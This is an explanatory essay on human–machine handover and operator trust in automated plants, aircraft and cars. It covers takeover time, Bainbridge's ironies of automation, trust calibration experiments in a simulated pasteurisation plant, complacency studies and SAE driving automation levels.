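# Human–machine handover and operator trust in semi-automated industry and transport

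## Why supervising an automated system is hard

Many industrial plants, ships, aircraft and cars run themselves most of the time and depend on a person to watch them and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A transfer of control between the person and the machine, in either direction, is called a handover.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, by the standards bodies ISO and SAE International (2021), gives the example of a car driving itself through a traffic jam on a freeway. When the car reaches a crash scene that its software can't handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage.

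The alert is a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene", and some UN rules use "transition demand"). Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first effective control action. The time budget runs from the request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can do. ISO and SAE define this budget only loosely for cars of this kind, saying that the car can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request.

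A handover fails whenever the takeover time is longer than the time budget. It can also fail when the takeover time is a little shorter, because the first turn of the wheel only begins a manoeuvre that itself takes time. Takeover time varies from person to person and from one moment to the next, so safety depends on how often slow responses exceed the budget, and a good average is weak evidence of it. Some failures come without a takeover request. In those cases, takeover time is measured from the failure and includes however long the person takes to notice it.

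### What automation leaves to the person

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle to supervise automated systems. It is mostly about process plants, where operators control continuous industrial processes from a control room, but includes some examples from the flight deck.

She argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that the people who had data on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers also automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, which can be an "arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. Usually they have to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call a more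 experienced colleague when it is not.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. He has to wait for feedback after each action, and when the feedback looks odd he can't easily tell whether the plant is behaving abnormally or he has misjudged his own correction. The need to take over usually means that something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the job requires more skill than average at a time when the operator has less.

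Diagnostic skill also declines without practice. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need shorter-lived knowledge of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation and must act on minimal information.

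Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's laboratory work on vigilance, published in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice when the alarm itself is faulty. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

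Her strongest argument is that the human monitor has an "impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person, taking more variables into account, so a person cannot verify those decisions as they happen. The monitor can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the monitor's judgement should prevail.

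The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing changes, so it may not apply to a busy road. The argument about checking decisions also seems weaker for driving than for plant control, because a bad driving decision often shows up in the car's movement. A driver can see the car drifting out of its lane without checking its calculations. The greater problem for the driver is that such errors become visible late.

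Plant operators can also notice a problem too late, because automatic control can hide a developing fault. A controller that corrects for a leak or a failing part holds the readings steady, so the trend becomes visible only when the controller can correct no further. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Human performance tends to degrade gradually, which engineers had listed as an advantage over machines, but gradual decline is a defect in a machine that someone has to monitor.

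She reviewed the remedies and found drawbacks to most of them. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, frequent practice on a realistic simulator can teach operators responses that gain time. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Staging artificial failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system. The best automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in that the job gives them little practice.

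Despite these difficulties, automation can improve performance. Bainbridge cited experiments by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but overall performance in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Automation seems to help most when the workload is high, yet supervisory control very often provides that help when the workload is low and withdraws it when the workload jumps.

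### Trust, and what people do with it

At one automated plant Bainbridge described, night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. Other operators leave a machine running when they should step in. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley gave these patterns the names researchers still use. They defined *use* as voluntarily switching automation on or off; *misuse* as overreliance on it, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions; and *disuse* as neglecting automation that would have helped.

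False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault. Over 10,000 checks, it will give about one true alarm and a hundred false ones. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will probably ignore the true alarm too.

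The fourth term, *abuse*, applies to designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. The result is the leftover collection of tasks that Bainbridge described, but calling it abuse places the responsibility on the people who created it.

Trust underlies both misuse and disuse. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined it as a person's attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the automation. Lee and See borrowed a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is therefore only one influence on reliance. A pilot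 who trusts the autopilot may still fly by hand because there is no time to set it up, and one who doubts it may rely on it anyway because the workload leaves no choice. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that someone trusted a machine just because they relied on it.

Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust, where trust exceeds the machine's capability, tends to lead to misuse, while distrust, where trust falls short of it, tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See added two measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A driver with high specificity might trust a car's speed control but not its lane changes, and trust its steering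 on a clear motorway but not in roadworks.

People can base their trust in a machine on its record (performance), how it works (process) or what its designers built it for (purpose). Trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one, which can be fragile. A long run of uneventful trips gives plenty of evidence about performance but almost none about how the machine will behave in conditions where it has not yet operated.

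In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) still use this vocabulary and start from the same ideas. They argue that designers should stop trying to maximise trust and aim for a suitable level. They surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and biometric payment, and proposed treating "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. Their respondents had watched a short video about a hypothetical system but had not operated one. A questionnaire like this measures people's trust, but judging whether that trust is well calibrated also requires measuring how well the system performs.

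Three more terms describe how supervision fails. Complacency is checking a usually reliable system less often than its failures warrant, and so missing some of them. Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments from 1993 and the grounding of a cruise ship. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation against other available evidence, or failing to act because no recommendation came. For example, pilots might follow a warning to shut down a healthy engine, or overlook a failing engine because no warning appeared. An operator is out of the loop when he or she no longer has the current awareness or the practised skill needed to take control, so even an attentive operator who has lost the skill is out of the loop.

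Matching an operator's trust to a machine's actual reliability solves only part of the problem. If a machine works properly 9,999 times in 10,000, the operator is right to trust it highly but will still not expect the one failure when it happens.

### Who watches and who takes over in a car

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard for road vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driver and the system divide the work. In the table below, the fallback is whoever must resume driving or bring the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

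| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4: high automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
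| 5: full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Supervision matters most at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road continuously and step in at once when needed, with or without a warning. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must stay receptive to takeover requests and to obvious faults such as a burst tyre. Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves safely when there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they cannot guarantee this everywhere, so the design still depends on the driver. At Level 4 it no longer depends on a person, at least not one inside the car. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) gives Waymo's driverless cars as the current example.

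A level of driving automation describes the role the manufacturer designed for the person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver. The latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps that principle and states explicitly that it is not a safety standard. "Level 2" on a specification sheet therefore means that someone is supposed to be watching, but it is not evidence that anyone will.

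The line between Level 2 and Level 3 has also come under commercial pressure. In an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a contributor to the standard insisted that there is no "Level 2-Plus", because either the person or the system is driving. Carmakers used the label anyway. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes an industry concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. Such a car's behaviour suggests that it needs little watching, but the driver remains responsible throughout the trip and is not guaranteed any time to take over.

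### Certification, safety cases and learned automation

Certification is a formal finding, usually by a public authority or a body acting for it, that a system meets stated safety requirements. It normally covers a particular use. In October 2024, for example, the safety commission for Washington's Metrorail was reviewing certification work that might let trains run automatically in specific circumstances, under a draft plan that kept manual driving for several others (WMSC, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that claim into narrower ones, such as that the brakes stop the train within a given distance, and supports each with evidence from tests, analysis or operating records. When the design includes a human supervisor, one of the narrower claims is that the supervisor will notice a failure and correct it in time.

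How well a supervisor catches errors depends on how often the machine makes them. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches 95% of the errors. One error gets through every 20,000 hours. Engineers then improve the software so that it errs once in 10,000 hours. If the driver still catches 95%, one error gets through every 200,000 hours. But if the driver relaxes because errors are rare, and now catches only half, one still gets through every 20,000 hours and the car is no safer. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how steeply attention falls. But using the driver's 95% from one version of the software in the safety case for the next ignores Bainbridge's problem, because it assumes that drivers stay just as attentive when errors become rarer.

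Supervision is harder still when the machine's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. With written rules, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that carries it out and test the conditions under which that code runs, although large programs are hard to check and the software can still be wrong. Engineers often turn to learning because they cannot fully specify the rule. Nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, so engineers train a network on many examples, which produces a very large set of numbers that no reviewer can read as a list of rules. Verification then relies heavily on testing, which supports conclusions mainly about situations like those tested. Retraining to fix one error can also change behaviour elsewhere, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

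Supervisors of a learned system also have little knowledge of how it works. Of the three supports for trust that Lee and See described, only this knowledge could warn them where the system is likely to fail. Without much of it, a driver has to judge the system by its past performance, which is a poor guide to rare events.

Regulators are setting rules for automated driving before these problems are solved. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won formal approval in June 2026, and its *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China had released a mandatory national safety standard by early August. Accidents and experiments from older industries, where the automation followed written rules, show how human supervisors perform. Recent cases on the road involve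 machines whose failures are harder to predict. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether an authority can certify learned automation as safe when that safety depends partly on a person who is supposed to be watching it.

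## How operators come to trust a machine: the simulated pasteurisation plant

Around 1990 the psychologist Neville Moray, working with Bonnie Muir and John Lee, began to study trust using a computer simulation of a food-processing plant. They could make a pump malfunction on purpose, which no plant owner would allow, then ask the operator how much he or she still trusted it and record whether the operator switched it to manual.

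Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt Muir's version of the plant. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, which shuts the plant down. The operator always sets the steam by hand, but can either type in a target rate for the pump or leave it in automatic mode, where it matches the flow of milk into the plant. In Lee and Moray's experiments, the plant made orange juice and had three controllers that the operator could set to automatic or manual.

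### What raises and lowers trust

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, reported two experiments with the plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, including errors that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but the distrust did not spread to separate components. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust had fairly good specificity.

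Operators used the automation they trusted and ran the rest by hand. They also watched trusted automation less, which is a sensible way to divide attention but can turn into complacency.

Muir had taken her theory from research on trust between people. She expected operators to judge first whether the machine was predictable, then whether it was dependable, and only later to develop faith that it would cope with new situations. In the experiments the order was roughly reversed, and faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start. Researchers cited this result widely for two decades. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and did not find that faith was the best predictor. In Jieun Lee's fuller account, dependability predicted trust best at every stage.

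A sceptic might put little weight on either order, and the questionnaire gives some grounds for that. Operators rated the pump's dependability by answering how far they could count on it to do its job, and their overall trust by answering how far they trusted it. These are nearly the same question, so it is unsurprising that the answers agreed. The replication also analysed only nine people.

### An equation for trust

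In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray studied how trust changes from one trial to the next. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Each participant ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. In some trials, the equipment's output differed from the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%, which Lee and Moray coded as fault sizes 1 to 4.

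The effects of a fault spread over several trials, so an equation using only the current state of the plant could not describe them. Lee and Moray therefore fitted a time-series model, in which trust depends partly on its own previous value. The coefficients appear in a US Air Force report by Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, which Lee and Moray reviewed. With the products multiplied out, the equation is:

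T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust, F is the size of the fault and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The current trial is t and the previous one is t−1. The full model also has a random term, omitted from the example below, for everything else that affects trust.

The first coefficient means that 57% of any rise or fall in trust carries over to the next trial. A fault one size larger immediately lowers trust by 0.74 points, about as much as a 12-point drop in performance does. The model accounts for performance separately, so this drop is a response to the fault itself, which fits Muir and Moray's finding that harmless errors also reduce trust. The positive coefficient on the previous trial's fault partly offsets the drop, so operators react most sharply when a fault is new.

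If performance has been steady at 80% with no faults, the equation settles at a trust level of 9.1. The table shows what happens when a fault of size 4 then begins in trial 1.

| Trial | Fault in trial 1 only, performance stays at 80% | Fault in trial 1 only, performance falls to 60% in that trial | Fault continues, performance stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
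| 1 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.1 |

In the first column, trust falls by 2.96 points, then regains most of that loss in the next trial. After that it closes 43% of the remaining gap each trial, so trust is still slightly lower several trials after the fault. When the fault also reduces output, trust falls further and recovers in the same way. When the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards 5.0.

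The real operators responded a little differently. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 results, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and could then recover somewhat while the fault continued, though not to its earlier level. The equation can produce a sustained recovery during a fault only if performance improves. If the operators learn to work around a bad pump, output rises and so does trust. Some of the apparent recovery of trust in the machine may then come from the operators' own success in coping with it.

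The model also predicts trust levels above the scale's maximum of 10 at any steady performance above about 88%, reaching 11.4 at 100%. It treats improvements and declines in performance symmetrically, but Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, told Raeth and Reising that someone who can do the job by hand will probably switch failing automation off quickly and switch it back on more slowly after it recovers. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nobody has explained why trust should be a linear sum of these quantities, and that the equation may apply only to the experiment that produced it.

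The Air Force report shows how little evidence there is beyond the laboratory. Raeth and Reising wanted to predict a combat pilot's trust, so they added a term for danger, gave the pilot a longer memory and assigned size 5 to a complete failure. Lee advised them that size 5 more likely corresponded to an error of about 45%. They kept their own value because they needed to represent total failure, but acknowledged that experimental data did not support it. Their curves of pilots losing and regaining trust come from a simulation, not from ratings by pilots.

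Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that studies of trust within teams typically last only hours or days, and question whether the patterns hold on long missions. The same doubt applies to studies of individuals. Sixty trials over three days can show how trust recovers between faults, but they are poor evidence of how ten months without a fault affects it.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

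An operator who loses trust in the automatic pump may still leave it running if he has even less faith in his own ability to run it. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, therefore asked operators to rate both their trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) reported that operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true.

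A hypothetical operator rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5, and leaves the pump in automatic. A small fault lowers trust to 6, but the operator still leaves the pump in automatic. Then a few good sessions at the manual controls raise self-confidence to 8, and the operator takes over, although the pump's behaviour has not changed. The switch would be hard to explain from the trust ratings alone.

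Operators also differed in how readily they used automation. John Lee built a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and an individual bias for each operator. It explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. This is a strong result for a model of human choices, but it depends partly on the biases, which describe operators' habits without explaining them. In a further experiment, the model still worked under different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

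Operators do not switch every time the balance tips. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled this inertia by treating each decision as an update of the last. Leaving out random fluctuation, the rule is:

P(n) = (1 − s) P(n−1) + s d

Here P is the operator's preference for automatic over manual control (no longer the plant's performance), d is the current advantage of automatic control as the operator sees it, and s sets how fast the preference adjusts. If s is 0.2, P starts at +2, and a fault suddenly changes d from +2 to −2, then P goes to 1.2, 0.56, 0.05 and −0.36, so the operator takes four updates to favour manual control. The numbers are invented, but the delay they illustrate matters in any system where the operator has little time to take over.

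If operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the machine against their confidence in their own skill, an operator with perfectly calibrated trust can still choose wrongly because he overrates or underrates himself. The fading of manual skill that Bainbridge described makes this worse, since an operator who only monitors gets little feedback on his own ability. Low self-confidence may also reinforce itself, because an operator who lacks confidence uses automatic control more, gets less practice, and so has good reason to be even less confident.

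### Why different measures of trust disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In a widely used one that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust and others suspicion. Questionnaires measure the attitude itself, but they interrupt the work, so researchers mostly give them between trials. Reliance is easier to record continuously, as the share of time someone leaves the automation on. Researchers also track gaze, assuming that people look less at what they trust, and have tried measuring skin conductance and brain activity. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues caution that such physiological signals are hard to interpret outside the particular task.

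Jieun Lee's replication shows how much operators' trust ratings can differ from their reliance on the machine. She recruited twelve male students and trained each for at least eight sessions. Three let the plant crash during the experiment, so she analysed the other nine. The pump could deliver exactly the target amount, deliver 10% too much, or vary at random around the target. Its display could be accurate, read 10% too high, or vary at random. Each student ran the plant under all nine combinations and rated his trust on a line that she scored from 0 to 100.

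Trust averaged 83.0 with an accurate display and 74.9 with a randomly wrong one. The effect was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 3% of the variance (generalised eta squared). The students kept the pump in automatic for about 65% of the time with the accurate display and 63% with the faulty one. Across all the runs, the correlation between trust and use of the automatic pump was 0.31, so one accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other, whereas Muir and Moray had reported a high correlation.

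Three of the nine students ran the pump only by hand and three others only in automatic, which probably explains much of this, because their use of the pump stayed the same even if their ratings changed. How much operators relied on the automatic pump also depended heavily on who took part. Muir and Moray's operators used it about 12% of the time, compared with 64% in the replication. Jieun Lee suggested that people had grown used to automation in the intervening decades, or that the manual controls had put her students off during practice. Either way, a reliance figure from one group of operators may be badly wrong for another.

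Drivers show a similar pattern. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) had 20 people use a driving simulator with Level 3 automation. The route passed a series of construction zones, where the car had to cross into the opposite lane. Drivers could turn the automation on or off at any time, and at stop signs and red lights they rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. The automation never made an error, though nobody told the drivers this. The researchers fitted a separate model for each person because drivers differed in which of these three states influenced their reliance on the automation. A driver who takes the wheel at a construction zone may trust the car less there, or may trust it as much as before but see a higher risk of an accident.

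Gaze can also be ambiguous. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The glance could mean that he has understood the scene, or only that he did as he was asked. When any system prompts people to look at the road, as attention warnings in cars do, their gaze becomes weaker evidence of what they are thinking.

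### Attempts to improve calibration

One approach is to show the operator the machine's uncertainty. In a simulator experiment that Tove Helldin and colleagues published in 2013, some drivers saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope with falling snow. They rated their trust lower than drivers without the display and took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Judged by gaze alone, the display might have appeared to increase trust. The faster takeovers are the best reason to think the display helped, because it was designed to help drivers take control when needed.

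Explanations are less reliable, because they can change how people feel about a machine without changing how well they understand it. Jieun Lee describes a 2018 experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues in which drivers received introductory information about an automated car. Drivers whose introduction encouraged trust relied on the car more and paid less attention, a clear effect on behaviour but one that a safety engineer would want to avoid. Feng similarly argues that when a car generates its own explanations, a plausible one can raise the driver's confidence without any change in how the car drives. Feng also cites work in which passengers rated a car favourably even though some of them tried to get around its refusal to speed.

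A third idea is to adapt the automation to the person. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a driver who trusts the car too much could get an earlier takeover request, and a driver confused by the car's behaviour could get more information. This requires estimating the driver's state during the trip. Their method combines occasional ratings with a second-by-second record of whether the automation is on, and produces a range of possible values for trust, risk and workload. For most participants, the estimates were consistent with the test data at least 75% of the time. The method also predicted reliance 15 to 60 seconds ahead better than a standard statistical alternative. The experiment did not test whether acting on the estimates makes anyone safer. Because the automation never failed, it also could not show whether drivers would have stopped relying on the automation at the right moment.

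Adaptive prompts are also harder to test than they seem. If a car sends prompts mostly in easy conditions, or to drivers who respond well, the prompts will appear to work even if they don't. Feng recommends assigning them at random in a simulator and recording when the car gives no prompt. On a test track, talking to drivers changed how sleepy they felt and how engaged they appeared, but it is still unclear whether they took over any better.

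Trust often recovers after a failure without any special effort. In the fitted equation, it returns after a few good trials, and several driving studies that Jieun Lee reviews found that it recovered fully with further experience. In one, by Johannes Kraus and colleagues in 2019, a takeover request lowered trust only briefly, and trust kept rising as the drive continued without errors. Other work, including some of Moray's own, found that trust recovered slowly.

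A full recovery in trust ratings is desirable only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. If the cause of a failure remains, a driver whose trust has returned to its old level is worse calibrated than he was just after the fault. Feng also suggests that a car's pleasant conversation after a driving failure could restore the driver's trust before its driving improves, and argues that researchers should judge trust repair by the driver's later choices about the specific capability that failed. If a car mishandled roadworks, for example, they should check whether the driver watches more closely at the next roadworks.

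### Whether trust is the right target

Some researchers think that calibrating trust is the wrong goal. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense only where someone can say what the correct output would have been. They imagine a hiker who asks an app which of two paths is shorter. The app answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the app's ability to measure distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

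They also complain that researchers often measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance the same way, by counting how often people follow a recommendation. If the two measures are identical, it is hard to see what the concept of trust adds.

The first argument is not very strong for a pump. The operator sets a flow rate and the pump either delivers it or does not, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for problems this well defined. The argument is stronger when a failure is unfamiliar and the operator has to decide what the plant should be doing.

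For anyone responsible for safety, a more practical objection to trust ratings is that accidents depend on what people do. Feng notes that a driver may willingly hand over control but be unable to take it back, while another may distrust the automation but be fully able to step in. On this view, designers should aim for appropriate reliance and measure it directly.

The best reply is that reliance is the goal, but trust helps explain it. Two operators may both leave a doubtful pump in automatic, one because he trusts it and the other because he has no time to do anything else. Accurate information about the pump's faults may help the first, but the second needs less work. A designer who measured only reliance could not tell which remedy to use. Measuring trust may also reveal overreliance earlier, because serious failures are rare and, until the machine fails, an operator who relies on it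 too much looks just like one who relies on it appropriately.

I find that reply persuasive only where someone has checked that trust and behaviour move together in the system in question. In the replication, trust rose by eight points when an accurate display replaced the randomly wrong one, but the share of time that the students left the pump in automatic changed by about two percentage points.

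## Complacency: the 1993 monitoring experiments and the grounding of the Royal Majesty

Operators in the simulated pasteurisation plant watched a pump less when they trusted it, which saved effort as long as the pump worked. To find out how much watching less matters when automation fails, researchers have to make it fail and count how many failures people catch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* with a flight simulation on a personal computer.

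### The 1993 experiments

Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch. Its reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level for some people and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others.

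After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and his co-authors presented this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Until then, people had mostly used the word when explaining aircraft accidents.

The constant condition included people whose automation was always poor, so a good record is not the only thing that leads people to check less, and a steady one may be enough. This may be because people settle into a fixed pattern of checking only when the machine's behaviour never changes.

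In a further test, people only had to monitor the systems, and they detected failures very efficiently whatever the automation's reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention.

This makes complacency different from the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge took from Norman Mackworth's work. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a blank clock face in regular steps and to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers had too little to do, while the complacent operators of 1993 were busy and had put their attention elsewhere. Shorter watches and rest breaks may help the first group but are unlikely to help the second.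 A driver on an empty motorway with a phone in reach could have both problems. The good results from people with a single task in 1993 also do not prove that an otherwise idle supervisor will stay alert, because the half-hour sessions ended at about the point where Mackworth's observers began to get worse.

### More automation and harder recoveries

To take over from a failed system, an operator must notice the failure and also have situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness, using a navigation task in which software advised people or decided for them. When the software failed, people who had left more of the work to it took longer to make decisions on their own, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley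 and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the software solve it. People who kept some part in the decisions lost less awareness.

A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 such experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise its finding that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

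The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, and −0.29 with situation awareness. These effects are moderate and varied a lot between experiments. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped when they had to do the whole job by hand again.

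The harm seemed to be much greater when automation chose actions as well as presenting information. In a comparison of the two kinds of system, automating the choice of action had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This makes sense, since a person who has to choose each action must keep track of the situation. But the figure appears to be based on only two experiments, so it is weak support for a general design rule.

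Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Taken on their own, the four experiments showed no consistent pattern.

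*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, with three degrees of automation and a manual version. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the crews' situation awareness rose as the automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They found no sign of the expected effects on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure.

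Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the failure of a valve in the plant, which did not close, while the computer system that helped the crew kept working. It was therefore unsurprising that the system helped people deal with the broken valve. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew how important various plant readings were, not whether they knew the current values, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the lumberjack prediction.

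The objection about the valve is strong. The experiment is good evidence that automation can help skilled crews handle a fault somewhere else in the plant, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself goes wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right about the students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. Research on cars has a similar problem. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. An engineer who needs to know how well people supervise a particular system will have to test that system with the people who will use it.

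### When missing a failure is reasonable

All these experiments count missed failures. Neville Moray, who had helped to start the research on trust, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself show complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a rare failure occurs. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and then show that the operator checked less often.

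Whether it is worth checking the automation depends on how often it fails. Suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort and always reveals a failure if there is one, and that missing a failure does harm equivalent to 1,000 units. If the chance of a failure is 1 in 100, the expected loss from not checking is 10 units, so checking is well worth the effort. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.1 units, and checking is not worthwhile. The break-even point is 1 in 1,000. An operator who stops checking a very reliable machine may have made this calculation, and so may a driver who relaxes as a car's software improves.

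Suppose that 100,000 drivers each face 10 such moments a day, with a failure chance of 1 in 10,000. Each driver will meet a failure about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The fleet will have about 100 failures a day, and if all the drivers have sensibly stopped checking, nobody will catch them.

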